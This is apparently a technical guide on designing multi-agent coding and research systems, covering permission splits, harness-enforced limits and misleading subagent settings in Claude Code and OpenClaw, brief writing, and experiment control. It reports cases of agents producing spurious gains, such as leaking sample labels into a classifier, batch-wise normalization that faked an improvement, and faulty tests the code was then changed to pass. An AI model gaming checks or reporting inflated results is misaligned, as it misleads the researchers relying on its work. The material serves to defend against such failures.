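The number of tools in a system is a poor guide to how it divides authority. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compared the source code of 13 coding agents and found that each had between 0 and 37 tools. Yet every agent that lets the model act on its own can read, search, edit and execute code. A builder therefore has to decide which agent gets each of these four permissions.

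Reading and searching are the easiest tasks to separate from the rest. AutoCodeRover, a bug-fixing agent, finds relevant code by searching the program's syntax tree, which doesn't require changing any files. Claude Code's built-in search agent, Explore, is limited to read-only tools, so it can search a repository without the risk of editing it.

Writing and running code are harder to separate, because programmers normally do both. *Agents of Discovery* (Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that assigns them to different agents. The system had to find signs of a new particle in simulated collider data containing 772 signal events and 121,352 ordinary ones. The agents also had a comparison sample of only ordinary events.

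A researcher agent leads the project and asks a coder agent for scripts. Although the tool for this is called handoff_to_coder, it is an agent-as-a-tool call rather than a handoff, because the coder returns its result to the researcher. The coder's only tool writes Python to a file, so the coder can't run anything. The harness checks each script for syntax and style errors. If it finds none, it passes the script to a code reviewer agent, which compares the script with the request. The researcher then runs the script and reads the output. It can also ask a logic reviewer agent to examine its conclusions and the files they are based on. Both reviewers start with an empty context every time.

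| System | Writes code | Runs code | Checks the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfiAgent | Code builder | Code builder and judge | Judge, which reads files and reruns scripts |
| Agents of Discovery | Coder | Researcher | Code reviewer reads the script; logic reviewer reads outputs and claims |
| Claude Code, default settings | Main agent and most subagents | Main agent and most subagents | No separate agent unless the user or the main agent asks for one |

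Giving the researcher permission to run code has an advantage in the training experiment. If it launched every run itself, it would know if easy-first training had six runs at different learning rates and the baseline had one. The coder could still hide the search inside a single script, but the researcher would at least see the script's output as well as the coder's summary.

The drawback is that the coder doesn't receive runtime errors directly, so the researcher has to relay each one. The split itself also caused some errors, because the researcher left out command-line arguments that the coder had explained. GPT-4o, the model with the most execution errors, also sent the most requests to the coder, possibly to fix those errors.

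Separate reviewers didn't catch everything either. In one run with GPT-4.1, the system reported that nearly 100% of the events were signal, when the true share was 0.6%. The coder had given the classifier, as inputs, the labels marking which sample each event came from, so it could separate the samples perfectly without learning any physics. The researcher noticed the result was implausible but misdiagnosed the cause, and the same mistake appeared when it repeated the analysis. An agent that can spot a bad result also needs to see enough of the code to explain it, or to have a reviewer that can see that code.

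Scoring is safer in this design because the harness kept the true labels from the agents and calculated the final score only after the researcher had submitted its answer and ended the run. In a separate set of runs, Diefenbacher and colleagues gave the researcher a tool that compared its scores with the true labels and returned the results. An agent with such a tool can tune its method to the test data, so a builder who offers one should keep a second dataset for the final score.

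### Models for different tiers

A tiered system can also use a strong model at the top and cheaper ones below. Yu and colleagues suggest that each bottom-tier agent could use a model specialized for its job, but they didn't test this, since their benchmark runs used GPT-4o-mini throughout. The coding agents that Rombaut examined hadn't converged on a design for combining several models.

Price per token is a poor guide to choosing a model. Diefenbacher and colleagues ran their system 16 times with each of four models in August and September 2025. They scored each run on how much the agents' selection made the signal stand out, calculated as the share of signal kept divided by the square root of the share of background kept. For example, keeping 40% of the signal and 1% of the background gives 0.4 / √0.01 = 4.

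| Model | Successful runs | Mean score | Mean cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 16 | 1.28 | $0.87 |
| o4-mini | 14 of 16 | 1.78 | $0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16 of 16 | 3.36 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5 | 16 of 16 | 4.46 | $1.21 |

GPT-4o cost almost three times as much per run as GPT-4.1, although its output tokens were only 25% more expensive. Two of its five successful runs needed very many calls. GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.1 came mainly from a few outstanding runs. All four models are now old. The comparison was between whole runs, so it can't show which role most needs a strong model. Lyu and colleagues came closer to testing that when they tried cheaper subagents, which weren't worthwhile.

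Anthropic has moved toward stronger models for one low-tier job. Explore used to run on Haiku, the company's cheapest model line, but according to the changelog, since July 1, 2026 it has inherited the main session's model, up to Opus. Anthropic gives no reason there, but a plausible one is that a weak search agent can miss a file without anyone noticing, because the calling agent sees only what the search found.

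By that reasoning, a cheap model is safest where failures are obvious. For example, an agent trying to run an unfamiliar repository either succeeds or returns an error. A cheap model is a poor choice for planning, because every agent below works from the plan. A judge weaker than the code writer may also fail to recognize the faults it is looking for.

In Claude Code, a subagent without a model setting uses the model of the agent that called it, so it can end up on a cheap model by accident. If the main session runs on Opus and calls a reviewer on Haiku, any subagents that the reviewer starts also run on Haiku unless their definitions name another model. A subagent's context window depends on its own model, so moving a subagent that reads logs to a cheaper model may reduce how much of the log it can hold.

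### How a harness enforces limits

InfiAgent relies heavily on prohibitions written into its prompts. The code builder's prompt forbids reading raw dataset files, for instance, but the agent could still read them with its file and shell tools. Current products enforce more of their limits in the harness.

Depth is the clearest example. Anthropic (2026) introduced nested subagents in Claude Code in the week of June 8–12, 2026, and changed the limits several times over the next two months:

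| Date in 2026 | Change in Claude Code |
|---|---|
| June 8–12 | Subagents can call subagents, up to five levels deep |
| July 7 | Agents become less likely to pass their entire task to another subagent |
| July 17 | Cap of 200 new subagents per session, to stop runaway delegation |
| July 21 | Nesting off by default; at most 20 subagents running at once |
| July 24 | Nesting on again by default, up to three levels deep |
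| August 7 | Cap of 200 per session removed |

The July 7 entry points to a failure in which a subagent delegates its whole task, adding a tier and another brief without dividing any work. A depth limit restricts how deep this can go but doesn't prevent it.

In late November 2026, the defaults still allowed three levels of subagents below the main conversation and up to 20 running at once, with no limit on the total. At the depth limit, the harness removes the Agent tool, which starts subagents, so the subagent has to do the work itself. Forks, which start with a copy of the conversation, keep the Agent tool, but calling it returns an error. The tool probably stays because forks share the caller's exact tool definitions, which lets the system reuse text it has already processed.

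OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* gives different defaults for that open-source agent system. Subagents can be nested five tiers deep, and each agent can have five active subagents. Agents at the deepest tier lose the tools for starting others. Because the limit of five applies to each agent separately, these defaults would allow 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 subagents at once. A second limit of eight running subagents per agent doesn't lower this total, because the limit of five should take effect first. Claude Code's limit of 20, by contrast, applies to the whole session. A builder using OpenClaw can get a similar bound by lowering the depth to two and the number of active subagents per agent to four, which allows at most 20 at once.

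A cap on the number of subagents doesn't limit the computing they start. Twenty subagents could each launch a training run on several GPUs, so research systems also need a quota in the GPU job scheduler. Budgets for model use haven't always covered subagents. Anthropic (2026) extended Claude Code's spending cap to them in late July 2026. Once a session reaches the cap, it can't start more subagents, and any running in the background stop. Time limits also need adjusting. OpenClaw's sample configuration gives a subagent 900 seconds, which would cut off an hours-long training run if the subagent waited for it to finish.

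Claude Code and OpenClaw both pass an agent's permissions to its subagents by default. In Claude Code, a custom subagent with no tool list inherits nearly all the tools of the main conversation, along with the permission mode, which determines which actions need the user's approval. An unrestricted judge can therefore edit the code it is judging. In OpenClaw, subagents inherit the caller's tool policy and sandbox restrictions. Stopping an agent also stops everything below it, which is useful when a planner has started the wrong experiment.

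Claude Code can also give a subagent its own working copy of the repository, called a Git worktree. The harness then rejects shell commands that would run in the main copy. Two code writers can work at the same time without overwriting each other's files, although somebody still has to combine their changes. Research projects usually keep datasets and model checkpoints out of Git, so a new working copy won't contain them, and the brief has to give their location.

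### Settings that do less than they appear to

Some settings look like restrictions but don't restrict anything in the situation where a builder is likely to use them. Anthropic documents several in Claude Code:

| Setting in a subagent's definition | What it appears to do | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A list of permitted types after the Agent tool, such as Agent(worker, researcher) | Lets the subagent call only those two | Claude Code ignores the list, and the subagent can call other types too |
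| permissionMode | Gives the subagent a stricter approval mode | The setting has no effect if the main session approves edits automatically, skips permission checks or runs in auto mode |
| disallowedTools with Bash(git push *) | Blocks one shell command | The subagent loses the shell entirely |
| A misspelled field, such as disallowedtools | Removes the listed tools | Claude Code ignores the field without an error, and the subagent keeps the tools |
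| A tool list for a subagent that runs in the background | Grants every tool on the list | Claude Code removes some built-in tools, usually without an error |
| isolation: worktree, with the experimental agent teams turned on | Gives the subagent its own working copy | If the main agent gives the subagent a name, it may start as a teammate in the main working folder |

The list of permitted types limits what an agent can call only when the agent runs as the main session. A planner that obeys the list when tested as the main session won't be limited by it when the same file is used as a subagent. Leaving the Agent tool off a subagent's list of tools stops it from delegating at all, and adding a particular type to the deny rules in the settings file blocks that type everywhere.

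The misspelled field may be the most dangerous mistake for a research system because nothing fails. The judge runs and returns verdicts, but it still has permission to edit files. The git push mistake is easier to notice, since a code writer without a shell can't train anything and will soon report a problem.

Removing a subagent's write and edit tools is also a weak restriction if it keeps the shell. A shell command can create or overwrite a file unless a permission rule or sandbox prevents it, yet one example in the documentation describes a subagent with three read-only tools and a shell as unable to write files. Claude Code supports hooks, which are scripts that the harness runs at set moments. A hook can inspect each shell command before it runs and block it. In Anthropic's example, a hook lets a subagent query a database but rejects any command that would change the data.

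Giving a judge agent its own limited account in OpenClaw doesn't take away its access to shared accounts. OpenClaw lets each agent have its own login details but keeps the shared ones available as a fallback, and no setting turns this off.

### Rights for the training experiment

In Claude Code, the planner of the training experiment should run as the main session, because the harness enforces the list of subagents an agent may call only in that session. The planner needs tools to read files, write plans and call the code writer and the judge, but no shell. Setting the depth limit to one prevents both subagents from calling subagents of their own.

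The code writer gets editing tools and a shell in a separate working copy. The judge gets tools for reading and searching. It should be able to open the configuration files and logs as well as the report, or it won't find the six learning rates. If it also has to rerun scripts, it needs a shell, which a sandbox should confine to a copy of the results.

None of the three agents should control the evaluator. A hook can run it whenever the code writer finishes and store the scores where the agents' shells can't write. The hook has to check that training is complete, because a background subagent can finish while a command it started is still running.

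Before the first real run, the builder should ask each agent to do something it shouldn't be able to do. For example, the builder can ask the judge to change a log, the code writer to start a subagent, and both to edit the evaluator. If an agent merely declines, the test doesn't show that the limit is enforced, because the model may have been following its prompt. The harness's logs should show that the tool was missing or that the harness blocked the call.

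## Planning the code and writing the brief

The planner turns the research goal into a plan for the code and then into a brief for each subagent. It has to tell the code writer to try the same learning rates for both methods, because permissions can stop the code writer from editing the evaluator but can't enforce this.

### InfiAgent's planner, step by step

InfiAgent's project_planner_agent starts from a requirements file that already contains some key code. Yu and colleagues prompt it to work in four steps:

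1. Split the project into scripts, and list the packages they need and the order in which to run them.
2. Write one design file for each script. It describes the script's function, its inputs and outputs, a very small test with the expected result, the script's name and location, and the modules it imports from other scripts.
3. Reread the design files, look for missing ones, and write a summary file. The summary covers the project's structure, which scripts call which, how to run everything, and the build order.
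4. Call the judge agent to check the plan.

The designs for the current script and for the whole project then serve as the code builder's brief. For the training experiment, the plan might look like this:

| Build order | Script | Imports from | Smallest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | data.py (loads and splits the images) | Nothing | Load ten images and check their labels |
| 2 | model.py (defines the classifier) | Nothing | Classify one random image |
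| 3 | order.py (ranks images by difficulty) | data.py | Rank ten images |
| 4 | train.py (trains with either method) | All three above | Train on one batch with each method |
| 5 | run_all.py (starts every run) | train.py | List the planned runs without starting them |

In the build order, every script comes after the scripts it imports from. If the code builder wrote train.py first, it would have to guess what the functions in data.py are called and what they return. If two scripts import from each other, no valid build order exists, so working out the order exposes the circular import before any code is written.

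The small tests catch crashes before a long run wastes GPU time, but they can't detect an unfair comparison. A test that trains on one batch passes whether the baseline is later tried with one learning rate or six. The design files also have no field for conditions that must be the same for both methods, so the code builder receives these conditions only if the requirements mention them and the planner copies them across.

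The judge is unlikely to notice that they are missing, because its prompt ranks compliance with output requirements, such as consistent file names, above everything else and forbids extra checks. The judge can confirm that all five design files exist and still approve a plan for an unfair experiment.

The prompts are also inconsistent in places. The planner has to keep its design files "extremely concise" but describe each script's function "in great detail". The code builder has to follow project_plan.md when it decides where to put a script, but the planner's prompt never mentions that file. The planner's summary is called project_design_summary.md. Anyone who copies these prompts should fix the file name first, because a code builder that can't find the file has to guess where to put the script.

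### Plans for turning papers into code

Other systems plan code from a finished research paper. *Paper2Code* (Seo, Baek and colleagues, 2025) describes PaperCoder, which reproduces machine learning papers. *DeepCode* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for the same task, and *RepLLM* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents one for papers on computer networks. All three systems settle the structure of the code before writing any of it, but they leave different decisions to the code writer.

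| System | Fixed before coding | What the code writer sees | Left to the code writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfiAgent | Scripts, imports, locations, small tests, build order | Designs for its script and for the project | Most of the code, and any setting the designs omit |
| PaperCoder | Files, diagrams of how they interact, build order, configuration file, an analysis of each file | The paper, the plan and all earlier code | The code of each file |
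| DeepCode | Files, a specification of every class and function, software versions, build stages, criteria for success | The plan and summaries of related files, but not the paper | The code, and the choice of the next file within the plan |
| RepLLM | Steps, their inputs and outputs, dependencies, programming language | The step's description and the related parts of the paper | Exact data types, then the logic, then the code |

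DeepCode relies most heavily on its plan. One agent maps the paper's structure while another extracts its algorithms, formulas and settings. A planning agent reconciles their results and can look up passages in the paper when they conflict. The code writer then works from the resulting blueprint instead of the paper. This saves context, but unlike PaperCoder's code writer, which still has the paper, DeepCode's can't recover any detail the blueprint leaves out.

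Seo and colleagues tested how much each part of PaperCoder's plan contributes by adding the parts one at a time. A language model compared the resulting code with the original authors' code and scored it out of 5:

| Input to the code writer | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Paper only | 3.28 |
| + overall plan | 3.40 |
| + file list and diagrams | 3.13 |
| + build order and logic of each file | 3.60 |
| + configuration file | 3.66 |
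| + analysis of each file | 3.72 |

Adding the file list and diagrams without a build order made the code worse, which Seo and colleagues attribute to confusion about which file to write first. Adding the build order and a description of each file's logic then produced the largest gain. The last two additions each raised the score by only 0.06 points, compared with a standard deviation of about 0.5.

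The configuration file, which holds the learning rate and similar settings, may matter more than that small gain suggests. In a separate test on 30 papers, it was the weakest part of the plan, scoring 2.93. When PaperCoder reviewed and revised its plan before coding, the file's score rose to 3.93 and the final code's score rose from 3.39 to 3.89. For the training experiment, a configuration file with one block of settings per method would put the six learning rates and the single default side by side.

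RepLLM focuses on the data passed between steps. Its code writer first defines the data types for each step's inputs and outputs, then writes the logic as structured English with explicit loops and branches, and only then writes the code. In a test without the stored interface definitions, later modules no longer matched the interfaces set by earlier ones, and the system treated a failed attempt to read its input as a success. Jiang and colleagues ran this test on only one paper, so it shows that these failures can happen but not how often. The definitions also aren't enforced when the program runs, so a renamed field can still go undetected.

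A plan can't recover details that the paper leaves out. RepLLM got the order of the fields in a network packet wrong because the paper had only a schematic diagram of the packet. Many of PaperCoder's errors were in data processing, which papers often describe too briefly. A planner for a new experiment has no paper to copy from, so it has to decide how to split the data, how many learning rates to try and when to stop training. The code writer has to make any decisions the planner doesn't.

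### What a good brief contains

*SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a personal assistant built from agents, notes that the brief is ordinary language rather than a typed contract, so the calling agent is responsible for specifying the task correctly. If the brief leaves out a condition, nothing rejects it, whereas a file-reading tool would reject a call that has no file path.

General instructions to write clear briefs don't prevent omissions. The orchestrator in *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models build AI agents, was told to give specific task descriptions and include relevant context, but it still sometimes left out domain rules, test conditions or the required input and output format. A single agent avoids this loss because it reads the task's specification file itself. A planner can avoid much of it by saving the conditions in a file and passing on the file's path, as InfiAgent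 does with its design files, instead of paraphrasing the conditions in every brief.

A good starting point for the brief is what Lyu and colleagues required of the orchestrator in their long runs. Each brief had to state which files the subagent owned, which behavior to match and how to verify it. The subagent had to test its own part before returning, and no two subagents could write the same file. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) adds the exact question, the allowed tools, the form of the report, and when to stop and report uncertainty. In research code, each of these items prevents a particular kind of mistake.

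The scope keeps the code writer from solving a different problem. If the brief only asks for better accuracy, the code writer may enlarge the model, which would improve the result without testing the training method. The handbook gives "fix everything" as its example of a task never to delegate.

A list of owned files prevents two agents from overwriting each other's work. It also protects shared code. If the code writer changes data.py halfway through the experiment, earlier and later runs no longer use the same data.

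The behavior to match includes the conditions that make a result valid. *AM-Bench* (2026) measured what happens when a task description lacks a goal, context or constraints. When context was vague or missing, agents used about 66,600 more tokens on average, and their success rate did not rise. When a constraint was missing, the completion rate was 0.5 percentage points higher than with the full description, but every completed run failed the constraint check. A planner that checks only whether a run finished would miss this failure.

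The brief should specify how to check the code, because a code writer that chooses its own check may pick one that is too narrow, as the single agents did on ProgramBench. For an experiment, a good check compares runs whose results should be related in a known way.

The form of the report determines what the planner can learn from it. *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of web search, found that information about failed retrievals often never reached the orchestrator, and that instructing subagents to report failures helped only a little. Asking for specific entries, such as one row per run, will probably work better than asking for "any problems", because a missing row is easier to spot than an unmentioned problem. The planner can also check the rows against the logs.

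A follow-up task may not need a full brief. *MS-Eval* (2026), a test of delegation, recommends resuming a subagent that already has the relevant context, which can be simpler than explaining the task to a new one.

### A poor brief and a repaired one

Suppose data.py and model.py already exist, and the planner sends the code writer this brief:

> Compare easy-first training with the random-order baseline on our image classifier. Tune the new method properly, train five classifiers with each method and report the mean accuracies.

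The code writer can follow these instructions exactly and still run the wrong experiment. For easy-first training, it trains five classifiers at each of six learning rates and picks the rate with the best mean accuracy on the test images. It trains five baseline classifiers only at the default rate. It then reports 91.2% accuracy for easy-first training and 90.1% for the baseline.

This gives easy-first training two unfair advantages. A better learning rate might have helped the baseline just as much, but the code writer never tested this. Picking the best of six results also raises the reported accuracy by chance. If the learning rate made no difference and single runs varied normally with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a mean of five runs would have a standard deviation of 0.5/√5, or about 0.22 points. The highest of six such means would be on average 1.27 standard deviations, or about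 0.28 points, above the true value. The baseline has only one mean, so it doesn't get this increase.

A repaired brief closes both gaps:

> Question: Does easy-first training give higher test accuracy than random order when both get the same tuning?
>
> Files: Write only order.py, train.py and run_all.py. You may read data.py and model.py but not change them. Do not use the test images.
>
> Conditions: Use the same model, training images, batch size and number of training steps for both methods. For each method, train one classifier at each of the six learning rates in rates.json, with seed 0. Pick each method's rate by highest validation accuracy. Then train five new classifiers per method at its chosen rate, with seeds 1 to 5.
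>
> Checks: First train each method on one batch. Then give all images the same difficulty score. Easy-first training should now use random order and match the baseline for the same seed.
>
> Stop and report before the final runs if either method does best at the lowest or highest rate, if the baseline's validation accuracy is more than one percentage point below the published 90%, or if these instructions conflict with the code.
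>
> Report: Write one row for every run, including failed and discarded runs, with the method, learning rate, seed, validation accuracy and log path. Do not say which method is better.

Both methods now try six learning rates, and the choice between them is made on validation images separate from the training and test images. The final classifiers are trained anew, so a lucky tuning run can't raise the reported accuracy. The evaluator scores them on the test images after the code writer has finished, and the planner draws its conclusion from those scores.

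The check with equal difficulty scores can reveal an accidental difference between the two training procedures, such as one skipping the last batch. Equal tuning could still be unfair, because six rates that suit the baseline might all be too high for easy-first training. The rule about the lowest and highest rates guards against this. If the best rate is at the edge of the range, the planner can widen the range for both methods.

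The repaired brief is much longer, but its experiment trains only 22 classifiers, 12 for tuning and 10 for the final comparison, while the unfair version trained 35. The code writer might not follow the brief, so the harness should also block the code writer's access to the test images.

### When a detailed plan hurts

A plan can also be wrong. Suppose the planner's design for data.py takes the validation images from the test set. The code builder writes data.py as designed and train.py imports it. Every script matches its design, but the learning rates for both methods are chosen on test images. The repaired brief would make this harder to fix, because the code writer is not allowed to change data.py. If it notices that the validation and test images overlap, it can only stop and report the conflict.

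Checking the code against the plan won't reveal a mistake in the plan itself. After coding, DeepCode compares the code with the blueprint, so it can detect a missing file but not a wrong blueprint. RepLLM also compares the code with the original paper, so it may detect the error. But it can't revise the overall architecture after writing it, which Jiang and colleagues list as a limitation to fix. Li and colleagues describe the same weakness in systems that plan first and code afterwards. If the blueprint is flawed, the code writer is stuck with it and has to work around it or fail.

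InfiAgent is stricter still, because its prompt forbids the code builder from writing any script outside the plan. This prevents the builder from adding unrequested experiments, but also from writing a small script to test the plan's assumptions.

Some evidence from bug fixing suggests that an incomplete plan can be worse than no plan. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, with four models and eight versions of its plan. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch it and validate the patch. All four models fixed fewer bugs without this plan, but removing only the reproduction or validation step generally did more harm than removing the whole plan.

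Extra steps could also hurt. When the plan began with running the existing tests, the long output seemed to lead DeepSeek-V3 to fix the test environment instead of the bug. Agents also fixed some bugs only when they had no plan. After repeated runs ruled out chance, there were only 4 to 16 such bugs out of 497 for each model, and some of the fixes may have come from memorized solutions. In the cases that Liu and colleagues inspected, agents following the plan wrote a faulty test to reproduce the bug, then kept changing the code to pass it.

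The study is a limited guide to tiered systems because its models are older, one of them often failed by producing malformed tool calls, and the plan was a general routine rather than a design written by another agent. Still, it suggests that builders should test a plan before adding more detail. Reminding the agent of the standard plan every five steps raised the success rate with all four models, so a long-running code writer may benefit from rereading its design file periodically.

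For research code, the planner should fix the decisions that make the comparison valid: the data split, the tuning, the seeds, the number of training steps and the interfaces between scripts. The code writer can decide how to implement each function, because a poor choice of implementation is easier to test and affects fewer files. The planner can't run code, so before fixing the design it can send a subagent to load the dataset and time one short run. A separate reviewer can then compare the plan with the original research question, which takes far less work than reviewing ten trained classifiers.

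The code writer also needs a way to challenge the plan. If it finds that the validation images come from the test set, it should stop and report the file and line. The planner should then correct the design, and it has to update everything that depends on the change, in build order. In the example, a change to data.py affects order.py, train.py and run_all.py.

Under InfiAgent's prompts, the code builder skips writing a script if one with the right name already exists, and goes straight to testing it. The old data.py would still load ten images correctly, so it could pass the test and stay in place despite the corrected design. Someone building such a system can avoid this by moving the old scripts out of the folder before asking for new ones, and by adding a test that fails if any image appears in both the validation and test sets.

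## Writing the code and running the experiments

Once the design files exist, the code writer turns them into scripts and tests each one. The code writer, another agent or the harness then starts the full experiments. Which of them does this affects which mistakes the system catches early and how much GPU time it wastes on the mistakes it misses.

### InfiAgent's code builder, step by step

InfiAgent's code_builder_agent handles one script per call. Yu and colleagues prompt it to work in six steps:

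1. Read the design files for the current script and the whole project.
2. If a script with the planned name already exists, go straight to testing it.
3. Otherwise write the script, including a main function that runs a small test.
4. Run the script on the smallest possible sample. A training script should use minimal data for one epoch (one pass over the data), or even a single batch.
5. If the output is acceptable, call the judge agent and stop.
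6. If it isn't, find the problem, change the script and run it again until it passes. Then call the judge agent.

The small sample keeps each repair cheap. But the prompt sets no limit on the number of repairs, so the harness needs one.

Some of the rules probably come from earlier failures. For example, the agent is not allowed to open image windows, because the sandbox would wait for somebody to close them. Any program that waits for a person can stall an unattended system. In *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026), one agent lost 39.2 hours because nobody answered a message about an account limit.

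The rule for passing the test is loose. A script passes if the execution tool returns "success" and the output "basically matches" the expected result, and it fails if there are clear problems and the tool returns an error. A script that finishes normally but prints a clearly wrong result meets neither condition. The agent will probably let it pass, because the prompt also discourages strictness and repeated rewriting.

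In the training experiment, order.py could mistakenly rank the images from hardest to easiest. It would still rank ten images without raising an error, and the system would then test hard-first training. The planner can prevent this by asking for a test that stops with an error unless a known easy image comes before a known hard one. The agent then doesn't have to judge whether the output is close enough.

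A program may report success even when something has gone wrong. Before the materials study began, two agents tested its setup for 65.5 hours and exposed more than a dozen such faults. One simulation exited normally after a fatal input error. Another program would have supplied the wrong database while reporting that it had verified the database. The researchers then made it a rule to judge success by the file a run produces.

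### Scripts that skip the test run

Yu and colleagues exempt entry scripts, such as main.py or run_all_experiments.py, from testing. These scripts launch all the experiments. The code builder writes the script and sends it to the judge agent without running it, probably because a test run would start the full experiments.

This leaves the connections between the scripts unchecked. In the training experiment, train.py can pass its test on one batch even though run_all.py gives both methods the same output folder, so one method's results overwrite the other's. The entry script might also try six learning rates for one method and only one for the other. Problems that appear only at full size, such as running out of memory or disk space, also go undetected.

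These faults can take a long time to show. Suppose the 22 classifiers train one after another, taking 30 minutes each. The entry script trains 12 classifiers to choose the learning rates, saves the chosen rates to a file, and reads that file before training the last ten. If the script uses a misspelled file name when reading the rates, it crashes after six hours of training.

The judge agent may not close this gap. It is prompted to run Python files where possible, so it could start all 22 runs itself. If it only reads the script, it may miss the misspelled name.

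A better solution is to give the entry script a dry-run mode. Each planned run trains for two steps, saves its model and calls the evaluator on a few validation images, with all output going to a temporary folder. The dry run takes minutes and would reveal both the shared folder and the misspelled name. It also lists the planned runs, which shows whether both methods get the same six learning rates.

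### Taking control of the run away from the code writer

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from a published paper and its code and tries to improve on the paper's method. The coding agent can read, write and search files, but it can't run Python. When the agent finishes a script, the system runs it with a fixed command and then runs a second script to plot the results.

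If a result file appears, the system labels the code "Non-Buggy". If none appears, a later attempt either restarts from the original code or repairs the faulty version using its error messages. Four attempts run in parallel, and the agent usually gets up to 30 turns for each task.

This arrangement prevents the code writer from running a script several times and keeping only the best result. But the label shows only that the script produced a file. In one project, the task was to detect images outside the known classes. The test code scored batches of known-class images first, then batches of other images. The agent added a step that normalized the scores within each batch. Because each batch contained only one kind of image, the normalization depended on which kind it was, and the method appeared to improve when it hadn't.

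Miyai and colleagues conclude that a human expert has to check such gains. A metamorphic test could also have caught this one by mixing both kinds of image in each batch. That shouldn't change the images' scores, but with this method it would have.

The rule for ending the search adds another risk, that a method will beat the baseline by luck. After the first working version, the system makes up to 50 attempts to improve it and stops when one beats the baseline. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of doing so by luck, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Miyai and colleagues acknowledge that some of their successful methods may have succeeded by chance. A final comparison on data the search never used would help rule this out.

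*Claw AI Lab* (2026) presents a less strict arrangement. Its coding agent has a shell, so it can run and debug its own code. But the harness adds a Python controller to each experiment, which the agent can read but not change. The controller enforces the time limit, reports the metrics, finalizes the results and detects values that are infinite or not a number. The harness also runs short tests and looks for invented metrics and placeholder code.

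A fixed controller can ensure that every experiment stops on time and reports its results in the same form. But if the agent's own code calculates those results, they may still be wrong. To ensure they are right, the controller would have to load the trained model and call the evaluator itself.

The published evaluation doesn't isolate the controller's effect. Two language models graded finished papers from Claw AI Lab and another research system and preferred Claw AI Lab's, but the two systems differ in many ways besides the controller. The grades also don't measure how many faulty runs the controller stopped.

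In *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the harness controls the order of the work by giving the experiment agent one plan item at a time. The agent writes an execution plan for that item, and a review agent checks the execution plan against the research proposal until it approves the plan. The experiment agent then has full tool permissions, but it has to request GPUs through a tool that links each job to a plan item. When a job ends or stops early, the platform takes the GPUs back.

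The review takes place before the experiments run on GPUs, when a missing baseline is still easy to add. But the reviewer sees only a plan, and the code may not follow it. After the run, the agent assesses its own results and the harness checks that the output is complete.

| System | What starts the full run | Check before the run | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfiAgent | An agent whose prompt isn't published | Small test of each script, except entry scripts | For the small test, no error and roughly the expected output |
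| Jr. AI Scientist | The system, with a fixed command | None | A result file exists |
| Claw AI Lab | The system, though the coding agent can also run code | Short tests and checks for fake metrics | The controller reports and finalizes the results |
| FARS | The experiment agent, through managed tools | A review agent approves the execution plan | The agent's own assessment and fixed checks for complete output |

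A job scheduler, which assigns jobs to machines on a shared cluster, can provide some of this control without a new system. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent could start training only through the cluster's scheduler. Over about ten weeks, it submitted around 150 jobs, which used about 2,400 GPU-hours. The median run took 2.5 hours, but the longest took six days. A single time limit would either stop the long runs early or let a faulty short run continue for days, so each job needs its own limit.

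### Waiting for a long run

Ordinary code can monitor a training run in place of an agent. In *Deep Researcher Agent* (Zhang, 2026), such code checks every 15 minutes whether the process still exists and whether the GPU is busy, and copies the latest lines of the log. The system calls a language model only when the process ends. Zhang estimates that asking a model for an update every five minutes during eight hours of training would take 96 calls and cost about $0.50.

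That is little money compared with eight hours of GPU time, and these checks can miss an expensive failure. If the loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) becomes "not a number" in the first hour, the process still exists and the GPU stays busy, so the run continues for seven more hours without improving the model. A controller like Claw AI Lab's could stop it at once, also without calling a model.

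### Two research systems at Amazon

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim et al., 2026) describes agents running more than 220 experiments over twelve weeks for Amazon's book recommendations. The team built on AutoResearch, a 630-line script by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. A language model edits a training script, runs it, and keeps the change only if a score on held-out data improves. Karpathy designed AutoResearch for five-minute experiments on one GPU.

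The Amazon team used the idea in two systems that different groups had developed independently. The slow system learns embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar books close together. The fast system gives each book a code whose first part stands for a broad group of books and whose later parts stand for narrower groups.

| | Slow system | Fast system |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent may change | The whole training script | Settings and model architecture |
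| Time per experiment | 9–19 hours on several GPUs | 6–52 minutes on one GPU |
| Relative cost per experiment | About 760 | 1 |
| Experiments | More than 60, in 6 series | More than 150, in 15 series |
| Agents | Researcher, Code Fixer, Criticizer | Researcher |

The slow system's score is Recall@6. For each book that a customer bought, the evaluator finds the six nearest books and counts how often they include the customer's next purchase. The fast system's main score is coherence, which measures how similar the books in each group are. This score weights the broadest groups at 0.5, the next level at 0.3 and the third at 0.2.

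In the slow system, an ordinary script repeats these steps:

1. The Researcher writes a complete training script, using the best code so far and summaries of recent experiments.
2. The Code Fixer looks for bugs and rewrites the script to remove them.
3. The system trains the model, and an evaluator that the agents can't change scores it.
4. If the score beats the previous best by a set margin, the system keeps the new code.
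5. If the best score has risen by less than 8% (in relative terms) over five experiments, the Criticizer writes a few sentences suggesting a different direction.
6. The system adds the score and a summary to a file that later experiments can use.

None of these agents calls another, so this is a fixed pipeline rather than agent-as-a-tool. The study can help a builder decide which roles to include, but it can't show whether nested calls work better than a script. The script is guaranteed to pass every experiment to the Code Fixer.

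The Researcher runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the other two agents use the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. Chandran and colleagues chose the stronger model for the roles where one wrong answer can waste hours of GPU time.

### Five ways the experiments failed

Chandran and colleagues sort the failures into five types:

| Failure | What happened | Slow system | Fast system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure fragility | Crashes, timeouts or garbled messages between agents ruined an experiment | 18% of experiments | 37% in the worst series (11 of 30) |
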